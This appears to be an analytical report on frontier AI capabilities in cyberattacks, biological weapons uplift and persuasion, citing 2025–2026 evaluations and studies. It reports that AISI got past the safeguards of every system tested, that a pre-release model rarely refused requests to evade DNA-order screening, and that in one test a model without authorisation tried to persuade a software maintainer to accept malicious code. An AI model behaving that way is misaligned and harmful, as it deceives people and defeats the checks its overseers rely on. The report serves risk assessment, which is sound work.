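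Governments have also begun to report attacks that seem to have involved AI. On 1 December 2026, ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) reported unauthorised activity on Canadian government networks, apparently involving AI tools. The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, according to Canada's foreign minister, hackers breached a system that issues export permits for products including nuclear reactors. The same article says Britain and the United States have also reported breaches of government services. Early accounts like these are weak evidence about AI's skill, because "AI-assisted" could describe an agent that ran the whole operation or a hacker who asked a chatbot for help with some code.

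AI systems have broken into real organisations, so AI hacking has had real-world effects. But nobody has yet shown that AI has caused a large rise in the total damage from hacking.

### How widely available are these skills?

To give defenders a head start, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, and Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and in June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

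Within a month, a competitor had a model that seemed almost as good. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. Epoch AI later found that these comparisons had made the two models look closer than they were, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and many tests were too easy to separate the best models.

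Less advanced models are also dangerous if anyone can use them. RAND, an American research organisation, asked people to attempt a set of hacking challenges with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. Even with eight hours, novices and technically skilled users almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking.

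The later study used better models, and its agent did the work itself instead of advising a person, so the user's skill was no longer a bottleneck. But nobody was defending the vulnerable systems in these challenges, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Developers cannot monitor open-weight models once people have downloaded them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, suggests that the gap has held. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5 came out, and the two models performed comparably on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's early ones. Neither model completed the hardest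 range.

Widely available models can therefore already carry out attacks on poorly protected systems, and probably some attacks on better-protected ones. They do not yet have the skills that GPT-6 Astra showed on Zero Energy. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with those skills would appear in the first half of 2027.

### Why did hacking come early?

AI probably improved at about the same speed at hacking and at coding, on which AI research depends, so faster progress at hacking probably isn't the explanation. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for its own hacking tasks. Over a year, these rates multiply the software horizon by 7.2 and the hacking horizon by 5.9. The difference is small enough to depend on which models AISI includes.

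AI does not seem to have started with a longer horizon in hacking than in ordinary programming either. Lyptus estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours for hacking, while METR estimated about 12 hours for the same model on software tasks. At Lyptus's rate of growth, that fourfold gap equals about 11 months of progress. Much of the gap may come from Lyptus's two-million-token budget, since giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens more than tripled its horizon.

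A more convincing explanation is that hacking requires less reliability than research. Suppose an AI system succeeds at 80% of day-long tasks in both fields. An attacker who needs only one success, and can try three times unnoticed, has a 99% chance of getting it. A research project that needs ten such tasks to succeed in a row, with nobody to catch mistakes, has an 11% chance. An AI system can therefore be dangerous at hacking while it is still unreliable at research, even if it is equally skilled at both.

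People also tend to hold hacking and AI research to different standards. They usually say AI has reached expert-level hacking when it breaks into a network without help, which is one part of a hacker's job. For AI research, they often wait until AI can replace the best researchers at everything. If "expert-level hacking" meant replacing the best human team on every kind of target, including hardened and closely watched ones, neither capability would have arrived yet.

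Shared skills explain why hacking and coding improve together. Mosk notes that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that AISI, after testing GPT-5.5, suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The similar scores of two companies' models support this view, but evasion did not improve with the other skills, which counts against a strong version of it.

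AI research and hacking share skills, which also supports Greenblatt's view that an AI able to replace the best researchers would already be an expert hacker. A company could try to train such a model to refuse to hack, but the model would still have the skill.

Hacking's lead over *partial* research automation is much smaller. METR dated the start of faster progress at Anthropic to October 2025, and Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November. Judged by their real-world effects, the two capabilities may have arrived at almost the same time, although METR was unsure how much AI contributed to the start of that acceleration.

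### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Chan and colleagues consider this a reason for some optimism, because both attack and defence in this field are largely digital and could move at the speed of AI.

It is hard to tell from first principles whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine advantages for defenders, including that they can design and observe their own networks and build several layers of protection. But attackers choose whom to strike and when, and they need to succeed only once. AI could therefore help the best-defended organisations and hurt the worst-defended ones.

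Mosk measured the effect of Mythos Preview's restricted release by comparing the large American firms that had access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. After the release, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and disclosed about two and a half times as many serious ones. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, so the extra discoveries did not overwhelm the people fixing them.

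Independent researchers, whom companies pay to report flaws, did not have access to the model. Those who had worked only on software from firms in the programme reported 57% fewer flaws in it. They turned to other companies' products, where they reported about two and a half times as many flaws as before, so firms outside the programme may have benefited indirectly.

Mosk found no sign that the additional disclosures also helped attackers, even though each published flaw shows them a possible target. Before the release, attackers exploited 1.4% of the favoured firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

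The share fell only because firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited stayed the same. For example, if disclosures rise from 1,000 to 3,000 and attackers exploit 14 flaws in each case, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.5%. The evidence shows that defenders found many more flaws without helping attackers, but it doesn't show that they reduced the number of attacks. Some of the repairs may still have prevented later attacks.

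It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from the model. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing brought a large increase in spending as well as a better model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage for defenders may have been that it raised fewer false alarms and rated the severity of flaws more accurately, which saves human experts time.

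The larger problem is that Mosk's results show what happens when large software companies have a stronger model than attackers do, as was broadly the case in spring 2026. They cannot show what happens when both sides have equally good models. Now that an open-weight model has matched Mythos 5, many attackers will be closer to having models as good as the defenders'.

Defenders also depend on customers installing repairs, a slow step that AI has not yet removed. Suppose a company takes 30 days to find a flaw, 5 days to repair it and 30 days to get its customers to install the repair. An AI that did the first two steps instantly would cut the total from 65 days to 30, but customers would still be exposed for a month after the company announced the repair, and an AI could help attackers exploit the flaw within that time. Mosk had data on when companies issued repairs but not on when customers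 installed them. Epoch AI expects that if skills like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to install repairs much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

Large technology companies can probably keep up, since they have money, experts and early access to the best models. A hospital or a town council that runs old software and installs updates late has none of these. Fixes made by others can help it only once it installs them. Against such organisations, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders at first. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security authority, warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

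## How much does AI help people who want to make biological weapons?

AI models now answer expert questions about viruses far better than most virologists do. There is much less evidence that they help an untrained person succeed in a laboratory, and general-purpose models still seem weak at inventing new biological threats. A model can have one of these three abilities without the others, though people often treat them as one. Similarly, a medical student can pass every written exam in surgery without being able to operate, and a good surgeon may never invent an operation.

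### Answering expert questions

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, introduced with several partners in 2025. It has difficult questions about virology research, some with images. The expert baseline is only 21.6%, and leading models had already exceeded that score when the test came out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for the model OpenAI released on 17 November.

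Scores on such tests are no longer rising consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and slightly higher on another, but lower on two more. These small changes probably matter little, because an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests, according to the group's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

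AI models can also write feasible plans for laboratory experiments. The UK AI Security Institute first saw them do this in late 2024, and it checked some of the plans in a laboratory. Models write these plans in seconds, while experts take several hours. By late 2025, the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at advising people on experiments that had gone wrong.

In another AISI study, non-experts tried to write a plan for a virology task. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who used only the internet (95% confidence interval: 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is a smaller multiple. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high.

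*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on a wider set of computer-based tests. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, reports that the novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests. But they did worse than the AI models did alone, so the novices sometimes limited performance even when the whole task was on a computer.

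### Why companies added safeguards in 2025

AI companies acted on this evidence before anyone had shown that their models could help a novice cause serious harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse and theft. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. In July, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can act on a user's behalf, as "High" capability in biology, which means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. It then took the same precaution with GPT-5.

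The decisions therefore show that the companies had lost confidence in their evidence of safety. They had once ruled out danger because their models failed written tests. The models now passed those tests, and the companies had no equally quick replacement. It was reasonable to act then, because proof of danger might not have come until there was an attack.

The safeguards usually combine a model's own training to refuse dangerous requests with separate filters that block them. SecureBio found a weakness in the training when it tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters switched off. The model refused only 2.1% of test requests for help getting around the checks that companies run on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all throughout. AISI has still found a way past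 the safeguards of every system it has tested, although this has become much harder for some kinds of malicious request.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful or more infectious. Scientists also do such work to prepare for pandemics, so it is hard to tell what a user intends. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence that Claude was bringing an attack closer. It was more concerned that researchers linked to hostile states routinely got around its access controls.

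### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on practical help comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 could use only the internet. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The AI companies' biological filters were off, so they did not hold the AI group back.

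The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a relatively safe virus that cannot multiply by itself. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main question was how many people would complete all three of the core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group. The rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

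| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of the differences in the core and extension tasks was statistically significant across all participants, and so few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut people's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting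 a doubling.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The estimate fits with other signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further through almost every task and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it cannot distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

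The trial may have made the work look too easy, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But it may also have understated how much AI could help a more practised user, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. More use alone would probably not have helped, though, since heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones.

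### Was hands-on skill the main barrier?

Many biologists doubt that a chatbot could turn a novice into a bioweapon maker, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A written answer can't easily teach someone what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Some commentators thought the trial confirmed this view, while others thought the models had not been good enough.

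In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and RAND tried to settle the question by reading participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. AI should help most with this kind of planning problem, because it needs only a computer.

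Rodriguez and colleagues worked out from the notebooks that only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. Of the others, 27 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four had used the wrong method. The original analysis suggested that planning had gone better, because 56 of the 60 seemed to have chosen the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, which implied that 44 people had a good plan and failed at the laboratory bench. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, of which only some were right.

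The success rate for the hands-on part therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The AI models contributed to the bad plans by frequently giving incorrect advice. If all 60 people had had workable plans and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been better at the practical work.

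The reanalysis weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier, but it doesn't show that such skill is unimportant. Just over half of the 60 went wrong at the planning stage, and well over half of those with a workable plan then failed in the laboratory. Even with better plans for the DNA task, at most 18% of the AI group could have completed all three core tasks, because only 18% succeeded at producing the virus.

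Hong and colleagues had expected the cell-growing task to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People can apparently learn some tacit knowledge from videos and repeated practice, so a novice may soon acquire it.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes that had misled participants. The newer models handled badly worded questions much better, which matters because novices often don't know what to ask or which details to mention. A repeat of the trial would probably find a larger benefit from AI. It is hard to guess how much larger, because better advice would get more people to the physical steps, where some would still fail.

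### Designing something new

Copying a known pathogen requires different skills from inventing one. An inventor has no published result to follow, and has to decide which ideas are worth testing and what to do when an experiment is inconclusive.

AI is still unreliable at these decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects, gave AI agents the information the scientists had at the time, and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the scientists had decided. This standard may be somewhat unfair, since a different experiment could have been just as good.

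The agents were much better at interpreting earlier experiments than at choosing the next one. A one-sentence hint could lead them to the right choice, so they often had the knowledge they needed. This suggests that AI may help experienced scientists design experiments more than it helps novices, who would not know which hint to give. Nearly all the public evidence about practical help concerns novices, and Active Site suggests PhD students as a possible group for future trials.

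OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document on abilities and risks published with the model, describes a more direct test of whether the model can invent threats. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might, so the test gives little indication of what they could have achieved by working closely with the model. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the main passages.

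Two other new evaluations in the system card cover harmless kinds of scientific creativity. In Bio-Probe, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a model could not have read the answers during training. This is a clever design, but the sample is very small. If these were 21 yes-or-no questions, someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. In EUREKA-Bench, a model develops new methods for predicting biological data, which are scored separately for accuracy and originality. OpenAI uses it as a proxy because open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody had thought to test for.

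Specialised models may be further ahead than chatbots. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used a different kind of generative AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any found in nature. Expert scientists chose the goal and did the laboratory work, so this is evidence of what AI can add to a skilled team. Tests of chatbots alone could also miss part of the risk, because a chatbot may be able to operate specialised tools that are better at design than it is. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards rebuilt published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them, and some of its versions outperformed the originals.

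### What can a simulated laboratory show?

If the physical work is the hardest part for a novice, a robot might do it instead. For the GPT-6.2 system card, Sequitur Research used a computer simulation to test how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out without help. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results. It designed the experiment, operated the simulated instruments, handled samples, dealt with mistakes and interpreted data, with no human guidance after the start. The project would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory.

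A simulation can show whether a model can plan a long project, keep track of it and respond sensibly when something goes wrong. It is safe and fast, so testers can repeat it with every new model. But simulated organisms follow rules that programmers wrote, so a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of. In a real lab, cells can die for reasons nobody understands at first, and an instrument can give a wrong reading that looks right. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes ordinary laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

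The simulation also assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility. Few amateurs have one, and a company that owned one could check what its customers were making. Success in the simulation would therefore be more relevant to a state or a large organisation than to someone working alone. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be cause for concern, which is understandable for an exploratory test but means that even a very high score would not trigger any safeguards.

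### Has this capability arrived?

If matching experts on a test counts as arrival, this capability arrived in 2024, at least for answering biology questions. That skill is probably widely available, since open-weight models have had plenty of time to catch up. In AISI's tests, AI has also matched or beaten experts at writing laboratory plans and advising on failed experiments. It has not shown the same skill at choosing experiments or inventing threats.

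The evidence for a real-world effect is much weaker. The one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit, and the models it tested are now more than a year out of date. No public evidence shows that AI has enabled a biological attack. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, which Bettelheim and Owens describe, 70% thought that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. The figure combines both answers, so we can't tell how many thought AI already increased the risk.

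OpenAI's thresholds give a different order, with biology before AI research. The company first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra, released 16 months later, is its first public model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI rates Astra "Critical", a higher level, in hacking, and still only "High" in biology. But it applied the first biology label as a precaution, without evidence that the model had the capability, so we can infer little from the 16-month gap about which capability arrived first.

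This capability is harder to date than hacking or AI research, partly because biological feedback is so slow. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. One machine can run a ten-minute software test more than 50,000 times in a year, while a two-week experiment can run 26 times. Slow feedback delays both training AI and measuring what it can do. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and the explanation for the failed DNA tasks followed in November, by which time OpenAI alone had released several stronger models.

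The other difficulty is that nobody can safely test the whole process of making a biological weapon. AISI can safely test hacking by letting a model attack an imitation of a company network, but no responsible group would ask novices to try to make a dangerous pathogen. Researchers instead use harmless organisms, separate steps and simulations, and have to guess how well the results carry over. The absence of attacks doesn't settle the question either, because very few people have ever tried to start an epidemic. Even if AI had made each attempt several times more likely to succeed, years could pass before anyone noticed a difference.

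## Does AI persuade people better than professionals do?

In short text conversations with paid volunteers, AI models have changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and elite debaters did, and have raised more money for charity. But outside an experiment, people rarely give a chatbot 15 minutes to argue with them about politics, and nobody has found that AI persuasion had a large effect on an election. Steering one important decision-maker might be the most dangerous form of persuasion, but there is hardly any public evidence about whether an AI system could do it.

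### Early studies

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people talk with OpenAI's GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts to change such beliefs had been far less successful. But as Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, the study didn't compare GPT-4 with human persuaders.

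*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared AI with people. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no difference (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), but the results differed widely between studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes most of this variation to the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

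Researchers in Zurich tested GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without the users' knowledge or consent. The AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. According to Linch, they changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's real users. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The study was unethical, and its result is hard to interpret because the invented life stories may account for some of the persuasion.

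### AI against canvassers and elite debaters

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, then rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

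The first experiment compared AI with three groups of human persuaders: ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could choose their issues and prepare in advance, and they competed for £1,000 prizes. AI was more persuasive than all three groups. Across the first two experiments, it moved people about 14 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters in the first experiment moved people 6 points less than AI did.

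In the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Separately, they limited some of the AI models to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
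|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI but lost to the unrestricted one. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The researchers limited the AI's length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

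The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, and AI moved people by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval: 4.3 to 7.5).

### Facts, true or false

AI uses the extra words to make more factual claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Many human persuaders relied instead on stories, shared values or careful listening, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those built on facts.

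The claims did not have to be true to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at spotting falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But an instruction to use only accurate information greatly weakened the case for the conspiracy, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to make that case. How much AI persuasion favours the truth therefore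 depends heavily on the companies that build and run the models.

If volume is AI's main advantage, AI may do less well in speech, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an older study of real debt-collection calls, gives some support to this idea. It found that AI callers were substantially worse than humans at getting people to repay, and that borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid less a year later. The AI in that study is now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would do on the phone.

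### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the average donation was about 21 pence higher among those who talked to Claude and about 7 pence higher among those who talked to a canvasser.

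AI therefore increased donations by about three times as much. The ratio of total donations would be smaller, since some people give without any persuasion. Linch objects that the sums were too small to tell us much about ordinary giving. The firm's record supports this objection. From 2016 to 2023 it raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Those donors gave their own money, which is a much harder decision than giving away part of a bonus that a researcher has just handed over.

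### Does the advantage survive outside the laboratory?

Linch's assessment, written for the research group Forethought in October 2026, places AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, which it defines broadly to include building relationships, deceiving people and swaying whole populations. A later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch 2026), rates AI much higher in laboratory settings, between professionals and the best humans. The lower rating rests on an overall impression that AI persuasion has changed little in the real world. It is unclear whether that impression is a good enough reason to discount the experiments.

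The most serious problem with these experiments is that participants have to hear the persuader out. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that requirement. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. Another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about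 1 and 21 percentage points.

Failing to reach some users explains only part of this tenfold gap. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its target users never encountered the subject. The secret instruction increased the share of users who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached. Reaching everybody would therefore have doubled the effect, but only to a fifth of that of an open conversation. The rest of the gap probably arises because a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but users rated even this restrained version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

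Another weakness is the reliance on single sessions, which could bias the results in either direction. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. But an AI system that talked to someone every day might renew its effect or build on it. Velez and colleagues saw no clear build-up over eight weeks, but their users heard the argument only a few times each. Nobody seems to have tested months of sustained persuasion.

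The stakes in the experiments were low, since people lose nothing by moving a slider on a survey. This objection is weaker for politics, where people also lose little by changing their vote. In a study during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, conversations with AI changed people's candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The objection is much stronger for decisions that could lose people money, a job or a friendship.

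If AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli looked for them in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans paid for about 90% of these and did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election, and using AI to make a video is different from using it to hold a conversation. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements.

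CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns' experiments with AI text messages, which are closer to what the researchers tested. In one campaign, 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. At that rate, contacting a million voters would produce 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. Even if each was as effective as the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain only about 360 to 710 votes.

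The AI's words cost almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to get people's attention, which also limits how much cheaper AI makes persuasion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

These findings justify Linch's lower rating as a description of AI's influence, but less so as a description of its skill. AI already argues better in writing than professionals do, but it is much less clear that it can do the rest of their job, such as getting people to listen and earning their trust over time. An AI that lacks only an audience could quickly become influential if people began to bring it their political questions. So far few do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned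 elections or voting.

### Individuals, populations and decision-makers

There is good evidence that AI can slightly change the opinion of someone who is willing to talk to it, in a single conversation. The evidence for large changes is weaker, because an average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved by 14 points or that a few people changed their minds completely.

AI could plausibly shift a whole population's views slightly, but this is unproven. In the basic-income experiment, the estimated shift was about one percentage point, enough to decide a close election. But the uncertainty range ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and the researchers had chosen an issue on which few Americans have firm views. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a high-profile election.

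There is almost no evidence on whether AI can steer a particular decision-maker, such as a minister or the head of a company. The experiments involved strangers with no responsibility for the policy they discussed. A minister has advisers, rivals and reasons to be suspicious, and what works on the average volunteer may not work on her. But an AI system might have months to study her and know far more about her than a canvasser knows about a voter.

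The nearest real cases involve gatekeepers, people who control access to something. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a hacking test AISI ran that summer in which a model, without authorisation, tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. It also cites reports that state-linked groups had used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. These cases show that both AI systems and people will try this kind of persuasion, but not how often it works.

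Gatekeepers such as maintainers may be at risk sooner than ministers, because an attacker often needs to deceive only one gatekeeper. If an AI system had a 20% chance of deceiving each of ten maintainers, and their decisions were independent, it would have an 89% chance of deceiving at least one.

### Why persuasion has no clean measure

It takes longer to check whether persuasion worked than whether a break-in did. The outcomes that matter, such as a vote or a lasting change of loyalty, may come months after the conversation, and the ten-month follow-up shows how misleading an immediate score can be.

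The feedback is also noisy, because people change their minds for many reasons. If half of voters would support a proposal anyway, an experiment needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 21 percentage points. It needs about 39,000 in each group to detect a shift of one point, which could be enough to decide an election.

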